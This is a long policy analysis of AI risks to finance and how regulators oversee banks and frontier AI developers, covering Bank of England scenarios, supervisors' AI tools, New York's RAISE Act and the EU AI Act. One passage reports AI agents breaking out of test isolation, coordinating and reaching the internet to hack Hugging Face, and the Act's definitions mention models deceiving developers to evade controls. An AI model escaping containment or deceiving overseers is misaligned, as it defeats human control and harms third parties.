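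To estimate how much a crash would hurt the UK, the Bank's staff modelled a 45% fall in US share prices over six quarters, along with a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs. In the model, UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs caused about half of that fall and lower share prices about a third. UK banks had already passed stress tests that were at least as severe, so the Bank concluded that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten the UK's financial stability directly.

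That conclusion depends heavily on the markets for US and UK government debt continuing to work well, as they did in the Bank's scenario. But many of the hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares also hold government bonds, and might have to sell them to cover their losses. Governments would also have problems, because investors expect growth from AI to help governments repay their debts. There was a small test in November, when Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. Some hedge funds made recent market swings worse by cutting their borrowing, but the effects on other markets were limited.

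The Bank also saw possible benefits. AI investment was supporting growth in several countries, and lenders have less to lose when companies raise money by selling shares instead of borrowing. But lenders can lose money even if AI succeeds. Early in 2026, new models made investors doubt the future of some software companies, which have debts to repay.

The cyber and financial risks could make each other worse. In November, Bailey said that AI investment could threaten financial stability if public trust in AI weakened or if profits disappointed (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*). A serious AI-assisted attack on banks might weaken that trust. Banks would then have to repair their systems while their loans to AI companies were losing value.

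### What supervisors could order and what they could only request

Supervisors had power over banks throughout these events. The ECB could set a deadline for action plans, question each bank about its plan and monitor whether the bank carried it out. EU law already required banks to manage technology risks, so the ECB did not have to wait for new legislation. UK authorities could use existing rules on operational resilience in the same way, and were preparing to consult on further rules for cyber risk. The Bank of England also began to consider whether some important systems should have to meet a higher recovery standard, such as a bare-metal rebuild.

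Supervisors had less control over the financial risks, but could still act through the banks. The Bank of England warned that firms might not know how much they stood to lose from AI companies, because some of the lending went through complicated structures. A supervisor can make a bank work out how much it could lose, and can object if the bank has lent too much, but cannot tell an AI developer to borrow less.

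Supervisors had to rely on requests for almost everything else they wanted from developers. Bailey could explain why British banks lacked access to Mythos but could not get it for them. The ESRB could call for European access. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could ask governments to support safe release, and said it was still working out what it could do within its mandate. The UK's first supplier designations in July did not change this reliance on requests, because they covered only cloud companies and the resilience of the services those companies provide to the financial sector.

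At the end of June, Breeden signalled for the first time that AI agents might need their own rules, according to teiss. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," Breeden said. But rules for the agents that banks use would not let a financial supervisor decide who could use a model like Mythos. The US administration had shown that a government could make that decision, and had left British banks waiting for access.

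## Staff, data and software inside the supervisors

A bank's plan for dealing with AI-assisted attacks is useful to its supervisor only if the supervisor's staff can judge how good it is. Many authorities doubt that they have enough staff who can do this. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covered 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of these, 48% named a lack of AI training as a main obstacle to using AI themselves, and 47% named a lack of talent. The same shortages probably also make it harder for them to examine the AI that financial firms use.

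### Generalists and specialists

Most supervisors are generalists. "They are not coders," David Geale of the FCA told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). They ask what a firm designed a system to do, what controls it has, and whether customers got the results the firm expected. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England compared this to supervising traders. The Bank cannot check every position in a trading book, but it can check how the firm controls its traders.

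This works best when bad results appear quickly. Customers will complain within weeks if a chatbot quotes the wrong fees. But a credit model that underestimates a risk that matters only in a recession may appear to perform very well for years, and only someone who understands the model could raise the problem in time. Geale accepted that the FCA would not itself spot a rogue piece of data in a firm's model.

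Every FCA employee had received some AI training by October 2025, according to Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, whose team had doubled in four years. A short course can teach an examiner to ask which version of a model a bank tested, but not to judge a difficult technical answer, so an authority also needs specialists. Mutton said it would be unrealistic to train everyone at the Bank to interrogate a model, but that the Bank needed enough skilled people to question firms' most important choices about models and data.

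In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced a plan to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, from nearly 500 to around 350, by the end of 2026. The plan did not cover the regional Reserve Banks, where most examiners work, but headquarters staff write the guidance those examiners follow. The cuts may not fall on AI specialists, but they make it harder to hire more.

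### What supervisors can see

The Cambridge survey found less monitoring of AI than the FSB's 2025 survey did. Only 24% of authorities collected data on AI adoption in the financial industry, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Fewer collected data on dependence on outside AI suppliers (18%) or on markets moving together because of AI (5%). In the FSB's survey, a large majority collected at least some data on AI use. The difference is probably mostly due to which countries were surveyed, since 79 of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey were from emerging and developing economies. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said authorities in these economies often lack the data and skills they need to use AI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

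Authorities may also be unable to use the data they have. In a survey by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works with supervisors, almost half of the authorities still had fragmented information systems (*High expectation but low integration*, 2026). Suppose an authority keeps its inspection findings and its register of suppliers in separate databases. When a supplier fails, someone has to match the two by hand to find out which of its customers have weak backup plans.

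The FCA gets a closer view of some AI systems by helping firms develop them. Its "supercharged sandbox" provides artificial data and Nvidia's AI software for experiments, and its AI live testing is for firms whose products are more advanced. Rusu gave the example of a firm that wants to turn a typed chatbot into one that can hold a conversation. The firm has to stop the chatbot from giving personal advice, and the FCA expects to see the work at each stage.

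Few firms take part in either programme. By October 2025, more than 132 had applied to the sandbox and about 50 to live testing. Rusu said the FCA had kept its acceptance rate at around 30%. If that applied to both programmes, the FCA accepted about 55 of the roughly 50,000 firms it regulates. It also chose the projects that seemed most likely to benefit consumers or markets, so it learns a good deal about promising products from willing firms but much less about careless firms. Even in live testing, it sees how a firm uses another company's model but not how that company trained it.

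In November 2026 the FCA started to share examples more widely through a platform that collects real cases of AI adoption (FCA 2026). This should help firms that did not get into the programmes. But the examples show only what other firms have tried, and a cautious bank may still want to know whether the FCA would object if it did the same.

The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025, brings in outside expertise. Its members are studying concentration among suppliers (including model developers), the spread of AI into lending and trading, the difficulty of explaining generative AI, and the possibility that AI could make trouble spread faster through markets. Breeden promised a report on this work in 2026. Members can tell officials where their questions are badly worded, as they did when they pointed out that firms define AI uses inconsistently. The consortium can't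 replace the power to demand records, because members choose what to reveal about their own companies.

### The supervisors' own AI tools

Supervisors spend much of their time reading, so language models appeal to them for the same reasons they appeal to banks. Estimates of how many authorities use AI vary widely, mainly because surveys count different things.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of authorities |
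|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Institute, early 2025 | Generative AI already in use for supervision | 29% (12 of 42) |
| State of SupTech Report, 2025 | Widespread use of generative AI | 2% |
| Cambridge, late 2025 to early 2026 | Advanced adoption of AI | 20% |
| Central Banking, 2026 | Any use of AI for supervision | 74% (26 of 35) |

S&P Global cited the 2% figure and compared it with 30% of financial institutions. The 74% comes from Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, which put the share a year earlier at 24%. Only 35 authorities answered the latest survey, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The most common use was summarising documents, and an authority where a few people do this with a chatbot would count towards the 74% but not the 2%.

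*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) described tools that authorities were building, without naming the authority behind each one. One tool processes the reports that payment companies' auditors submit. It first converts the scans, slides and tables in which they arrive to text. A language model then summarises each report by topic and sorts companies by how well they comply, which helps officials decide which to examine next. Another authority was developing a tool that checks whether a bank's recovery plan contains the required elements and explains its findings, but leaves the final evaluation to a person.

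A third tool, also in development, would analyse the minutes of bank board meetings and estimate how much each director dominates the discussion. This could help supervisors spot a chief executive whom nobody challenges. But banks write these summaries themselves, and once they know how the tool works, they can easily record more disagreement than there was.

The ECB's Athena tool searches and compares millions of documents, including past supervisory assessments. Its Heimdall tool reads the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed directors and flags answers that need a closer look. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's Apollo tool analyses trading data for signs of price manipulation and helps investigators decide which cases to pursue.

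Breeden wrote that the Bank of England uses AI to help forecast economic growth and bank distress, and has given its staff off-the-shelf assistants. The PRA was exploring language models that extract data from documents and let supervisors question a database in ordinary English. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), the FCA is among the regulators that have turned to AI agents because they find it hard to hire. In October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said agents could help staff review cases and notice gaps in intelligence, while people would still make the difficult judgements (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*). Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that by December agencies were also using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

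### Whether the tools help

There is much more evidence that supervisors use these tools than that the tools improve supervision. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of authorities said they found it difficult to measure the value of AI. The most common use was market surveillance and detecting misconduct, but only 9% had fully deployed a tool for this and 22% were running a pilot. For monitoring systemic risk, 4% had fully deployed one. Prenio found only one authority with a generative AI tool that staff had to use for a supervisory task. Elsewhere, using the tools was optional, and the problems authorities mentioned most often were inaccurate answers and reluctant users.

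In the United States, the SEC has brought cases using an older kind of data analysis. Its staff searched companies' reported earnings per share for suspicious patterns, and in September 2020 the SEC announced the first settlements from this work. The carpet maker Interface and the bank Fulton Financial together paid $6.5 million. The settlements show that the method can find real violations, but they don't show how many false leads the staff followed.

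Investigators can spend most of their time on false leads. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of the 10,000 accounts in a market are manipulating prices. A tool flags 80% of the manipulators, or 40 accounts, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 500. About 7% of the flagged accounts are manipulators. If each account takes a day to investigate, checking all 540 would take one person more than two years.

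The tool is still valuable. Investigators would need 13.5 days to find each manipulator with it, compared with about 200 days if they chose accounts at random. But it would not let an authority manage with fewer investigators, because it produces more leads than a small team can follow. It would also miss ten manipulators, and the authority would not know about them unless it checked some of the accounts that the tool had cleared.

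Authorities could measure a tool's benefit by recording how many staff hours each confirmed case takes before and after they introduce it, and by running it on old cases to see which it would have missed. *High expectation but low integration* similarly argues that authorities should judge information systems by how effective they make supervision, as well as by how well the technology works.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

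In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the UK authorities were taking a risky "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" description, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They argued that existing rules already applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk.

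Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April and agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and financial markets, adding AI to its tests of firms' cyber security and operations, and working on simulations of herding. It had also asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The committee had some basis for its phrase. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee told the MPs that the Bank's job was to monitor whether the risks were growing, and that it would then respond. Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate. Rusu gave a reasonable defence of this approach, saying that an early rule might have kept AI out of credit decisions, where the FCA had since seen it produce better results for some customers.

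Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos tested the Bank's reply six days after the date of the letter. The Bank had already considered this kind of danger, and a taskforce of authorities and firms had published two severe scenarios, in which attackers used new AI technologies, for banks to practise with. But this did not give British banks access to the model.

The Bank has since published much of the analysis that Breeden described, including its three scenarios for AI-assisted attacks and its model of a crash in US share prices. The herding simulations have not yet produced results. The Treasury's designation of four cloud companies in July met only part of the committee's request.

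The Bank's scenarios do less than the committee asked for, because they did not make individual firms show how they would cope. A model of the economy can't show whether a particular firm's backup for its AI system would work. The Bank already has a suitable exercise, a cyber and operational stress test. Hall described it as assuming that an important service has failed and examining how quickly firms could recover. The Bank could run it with the most widely used AI model as the failed service and publish the combined results.

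The committee was therefore wrong if it meant that the Bank was only waiting. Its complaint was fairer about the authorities' actions than about their research, since they have done much more to study AI than to make firms prove they are ready for it.

### Relying on the companies they watch

Supervisors use many of the same AI suppliers as banks. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of authorities used OpenAI's models, compared with 76% of the industry. Microsoft's Azure was the most popular cloud among authorities, used by 39%, and about half of those also used Microsoft's AI models. Prenio found that supervisors widely used public tools such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek for basic work on documents. The FCA's sandbox depends on Nvidia's software.

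If banks and their supervisor rely on the same cloud, an outage could stop the banks from making payments and the supervisor from opening the dashboard that shows which banks are in trouble. A supervisor that enters a bank's confidential data into a rented model is also trusting the model's provider to protect that data, even though it may have to investigate that provider.

Errors would be harder to notice if a bank and its supervisor used the same language model. For example, a model used to write a bank's recovery plan might wrongly estimate that the bank could sell a certain type of loan within a week. If the supervisor checks the plan with the same model, it may approve the estimate. A different model would be more likely to catch the mistake.

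Some authorities avoid the problem by using less technology. In the Cambridge survey, 46% had no cloud services and 24% used no foundation models. This keeps their data in-house, but Prenio found that outdated computer systems were among the most common obstacles to using generative AI. Rusu preferred spreading the work across several suppliers, so that one could take over if another failed.

Supervisors could ask of themselves what they ask of banks. Each could list its work that depends on AI, name the supplier and model, and practise doing the most urgent tasks without AI. Banks would have less reason to complain about providing this information if the authority asking for it had published its own. Breeden did not say who supplies the Bank's AI assistants.

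### Compared with the bodies that test frontier models

Governments have also set up public bodies to test frontier models, but these are small compared with financial supervisors. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. The FCA had about 5,000 employees and a budget of nearly £800 million, about 12 times the institute's.

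For each company it has to understand, however, the institute has more staff than the FCA. The FCA has roughly one employee for every ten firms, while the institute has at least ten technical staff for each developer if it concentrates on ten. It also has access to far more computing power than a financial supervisor normally needs. The institute is therefore much better equipped than the FCA to judge what a frontier model can do. Breeden wrote that the Bank works closely with it on the risks of frontier AI agents. Borrowing the institute's specialists makes more sense than hiring a rival team, as long as the institute has time to answer questions about payments and trading as well as its own.

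The institute lacks the FCA's legal powers, so it needs developers' agreement to test their models before release. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers under the EU's AI Act, but in 2025 it had little more than 125 staff, many of whom worked on policy or law instead of testing. Financial supervisors also have an advantage in funding, because the FCA charges the firms it regulates, while the institute depends on the government's spending plans. All of these bodies compete with AI companies for the same few specialists, as will the new office for overseeing AI developers at New York's financial regulator.

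## Financial regulators that already reach AI developers

New York has put its bank and insurance regulator in charge of overseeing frontier AI developers. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the regulator several of the tools that supervisors use on banks, but not the strongest ones. Securities law and the European Union's AI Act also bring developers into contact with financial authorities, for narrower purposes.

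### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that parts were too vague, and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, assigns the work to "an office within the Department of Financial Services" that reports to the department's head. The online code in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms the January date.

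The office is the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The head of the department told the New York State Assembly about earlier work at the Federal Reserve on emerging risks, including AI. Both know regulation well. For technical expertise, the office might get help from a research centre that Governor Hochul announced in November, whose staff will examine whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

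### Who must register and what they must report

The Act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the company counts as a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

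| What a large developer provides | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement with its names, addresses, contacts and main owners | Every two years, and after important changes | The office, which publishes a list of registered developers |
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a model | By the time it releases a new or substantially changed model | The public |
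| Summary of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | The office |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | The office |

Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small one that did not report an incident would not face a fine under the Act.

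The revenue test also applies with a delay. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not have to register until 2028, however capable its models were. A new bank, by contrast, needs a licence before it can take deposits.

The safety framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, which the UK's supplier regime mostly leaves out. The developer sets its own danger thresholds. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* concludes that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show they have considered the risks.

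A developer must comply with the framework it has published, but this is a weak constraint because the developer can change the framework. If a new model exceeded the framework's danger threshold, the developer could raise the threshold, release the model, and publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Readers would find out about the change, and the developer could not lawfully mislead them about the risk.

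### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

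This definition does not count falls in the value of equity as property damage, which is surprising in a law that a financial regulator administers. A model's theft of $2 billion from bank accounts, carried out on its own, could qualify as a catastrophe, but if AI agents' trades wiped $200 billion off share prices, the loss would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers:

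- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

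The 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The department's cybersecurity rules for financial firms also set a 72-hour reporting deadline, so its staff are used to incomplete early reports.

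The definition could miss incidents like the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, and worked together to reach the internet. The Act would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if it injured someone, did more than $1 billion of damage, or involved the agents deceiving the company. Escaping from a test is not necessarily deception, and lawyers could argue about whether it was long after the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline.

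Such an escape might still appear in the quarterly summary, but perhaps three months later. UK financial supervisors have a better approach to near misses, because they can ask a designated supplier for its records of them. New York's office could move towards this approach without new legislation, because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

### Bank supervision without examiners

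Several parts of the Act resemble bank supervision. Developers report regularly and in confidence, and their incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The office may share reports with other authorities, and Narayan proposes using a platform that financial regulators already use. Large developers also pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs, as banks and insurers pay for much of their own supervision.

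A further advantage of putting the office inside a financial regulator is that the department could hear about the same model from its developer and from the banks that use it. The department has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful AI model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. In December it also began asking about AI agents that financial companies, AI developers and others offer to consumers (Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026)). But the Act restricts access to reports on developers' internal use of models, so the department will have to decide how much its bank examiners may know.

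The most important tool the office lacks is examination. The Act does not let officials enter a developer's premises, interview its engineers, read its internal records or test its models. If a developer reports that its safeguards work, the office can compare the report with the published framework and with tips from the public, but it cannot inspect the safeguards itself. The power to add reporting requirements probably would not extend to inspections.

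The office also has no power to stop a release. An earlier version of the bill would have barred developers from releasing models they found unreasonably dangerous in their own tests, according to Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. The final text instead requires them to describe how they review the risks before deciding whether to release a model.

The registration rule is weaker than bank licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its statement and paid its share of the costs, according to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). But the Act gives no safety grounds for refusing a statement, whereas a supervisor can refuse or revoke the licence of a bank it considers unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs, according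 to the companion bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*.

Penalties for more serious violations are larger but still small for these companies. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so the maximum first fine would cost it about eight minutes' revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more. On 17 November, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)) and investigate other potential harms from AI (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)).

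### Arguments over the New York law

Transformer's article supported the original bill and compared it with the cyber security rules that New York introduced for financial institutions in 2017. It argued that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but race to the bottom if nobody enforces those practices. It also cited New York's experience with the 2017 rules in response to warnings that regulation would drive companies away.

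The comparison supports a stronger law than the one New York enacted. The department can examine the banks covered by its cyber security rules, and a senior executive at each bank must sign a yearly statement about whether it complied. The RAISE Act requires neither examinations nor a signed statement. Hochul approved a weaker version than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

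The White House opposes this kind of state AI regulation. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the office could lose some of its powers soon after it starts work. Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and plans to make AI regulation a key topic of her annual State of the State address (Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

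New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So far, the largest states have avoided a patchwork of different safety frameworks, which would be a serious problem.

### California's reports and Illinois's audits

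California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found that it covers largely the same companies as New York's law. The two differ mainly in who oversees the companies and how quickly they must report incidents. Californian developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, compared with three days for reports in New York. An emergency agency is well placed to respond to a disaster but has less experience than a financial regulator in routinely monitoring companies. New York also added, among other things, a registration system and a power to make rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of the state's provisions as a marked departure from the Californian model.

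California's SB 53 does more than New York's law to protect employees who report dangers. This protection could partly make up for the lack of examiners, because engineers may know about problems that aren't in the company's reports. New York's attorney general has a portal for whistleblowers in technology companies, but it is of little use to employees who expect to lose their jobs for using it.

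Illinois has gone further in checking what developers say. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit requirement starts in 2028, and the rest of the law takes effect at the start of 2027.

| Feature | Where | Closest financial tool | Main weakness by comparison |
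|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and list of owners | New York | Bank licence | No safety grounds for refusal |
| Published safety framework | All three states | Public disclosure by banks | Developers set their own thresholds |
| Incident reports | All three states | Incident reports by banks | Narrow definitions can leave out near misses |
| Confidential risk summaries | New York and California | Regular reporting | No common format for comparing companies |
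| Annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Audit of a company's accounts | No established auditing standards |
| Fees from developers | New York | Fees from supervised firms | Few companies to share the cost |

Unlike an examiner, who works for the state, an auditor normally works for the company being audited. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Audits of AI developers will need similar protections, particularly if only a few firms have the skills to do them.

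Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, whereas there is much less agreement about what counts as a safe model. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could get a clean report. Even so, this would improve on New York's system, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. New York's office could perhaps use its rule-making power to have developers send it their Illinois audit reports, which would give it some independent evidence without an inspection power of its own.

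CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus in these state laws and in international approaches that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement on who should check that the frameworks work.

### What investors learn about a developer

Securities law reaches AI developers because they want to raise money from the public. A company that sells shares or bonds to the public in the United States must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. It files accounts every quarter, has an outside auditor check them every year, and describes the main risks to its business. If it decides that a cyber-attack it has suffered is important to investors, it must disclose the attack within four business days. The SEC can punish misleading statements, and investors can sue over them, whereas the RAISE Act gives private individuals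 no such right.

Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 shows how much this can reveal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that lenders can exchange for shares. Such notes usually become more valuable when the company does, and the increase can appear in its accounts as a loss even though it has paid out no cash.

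The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. This figure could be more useful to a financial supervisor than anything in a RAISE Act registration, because it helps show how much Anthropic's suppliers, and the banks and bondholders that finance them, depend on its continued growth. None of the three state laws requires a developer to show that it can pay its bills.

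But investor disclosure covers dangers to other people only when they could also cost investors money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is worth $500 billion, and that each year its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the courts had a 10% chance of holding the company responsible, and it could pay no more than it was worth, its shareholders' expected loss would be:

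1/1,000 × 10% × $500 billion = $50 million

This is a twentieth of the expected damage to everyone else and 0.01% of the company's value, so an investor might reasonably pay more attention to chip prices.

Companies can also meet their duty to describe risks without revealing much. A company can warn in general terms that its model might help criminals without disclosing how often the model did so in tests. Lawyers have good reason to include many such warnings, because these warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid the danger.

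In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its important effects on their business. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on existing general rules rather than write new ones for each technology. Existing rules already cover some false claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of it. Both cases concerned false marketing to clients and investors, and neither involved a dangerous model.

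Securities disclosure duties also depend on how a company raises money, and a developer that sells its shares only to a small group of private investors can avoid most of them. The RAISE Act applies whether or not a company is listed. Under the Act, a private developer must tell the New York office about everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a listed developer must name only those who own at least half. Securities law partly fills this gap because it already requires large shareholders in listed companies to identify themselves.

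### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act gives financial supervisors authority mainly over how financial firms use AI. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, the national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act, although a country may choose another authority. The enforcing authority can demand the system's documentation and the data used to train and test it.

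The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society, so the term covers much more than trouble in the financial system.

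The Commission has powers that New York's office lacks. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The rules for high-risk uses were also due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The AI Office can therefore already enforce the rules for a developer's model. Until December 2027, supervisors cannot apply the Act's high-risk rules to a bank that uses the model to score borrowers, but they can still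 rely on ordinary banking law.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause to the EU AI Act because they considered its rules unclear and too complicated. But in November 2025 the European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking law, though it expected that combining the two would take some work.

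Keeping bank supervisors in charge of banks' AI makes sense because they already understand lending and can judge a credit-scoring system as part of a bank's wider controls. Their job is harder when a problem originates in the general-purpose model on which a bank built its tool. For example, a supervisor might find that a credit tool treats some applicants unfairly and suspect that the model is the cause. If the supervisor cannot get the information it needs from the developer, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This gives European bank supervisors a legal way to learn about a frontier model without overseeing its developer. But the bank could keep using the tool to make lending decisions during those 30 days unless the supervisor tells it to stop.

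## Applying stress tests, examiners and failure plans to AI developers

Large banks undergo regular stress tests, have permanent teams of examiners and file plans for their own failure. No law yet requires frontier AI developers to do all of this, although members of the US Congress have drafted a bill that would put government evaluators inside the companies. The tools have a mixed record in banking, and each would have to be adapted to address the dangers of AI.

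### Regulating the company or the model

Bank supervisors judge a bank as a whole, because a company can be dangerous even when each of its parts looks safe. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that the US government issued or backed. An examiner who checked each bond would have found almost no risk of default. But the bonds lost market value when interest rates rose, and depositors could withdraw most of their money at any time. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

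Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One reason, which Ball had given in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that the frontier moves so quickly that a threshold based on a model's features soon goes out of date. Another is that some dangers, such as poor security or careless internal use of unreleased models, come from the company rather than from any one model.

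Deciding which companies to cover is harder. A law that applied only to developers spending over $1 billion a year on research would not cover a start-up that spent $100 million adapting an open-weight model, even if the result was dangerous. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes starting with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and letting the government add others case by case. Examiners could then look at everything a covered company does, not just the model that met the threshold.

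### How bank stress tests work

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus its debts. It lets the bank absorb losses and still repay its depositors. Regulators compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Under the simplest rules, a business loan is counted in full and a loan to a safe government isn't counted.

Suppose a bank has $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. Supervisors specify a severe recession and estimate that the bank would lose $25 billion, or 5% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets stay the same, the ratio after the losses is:

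12% − 5% = 7%

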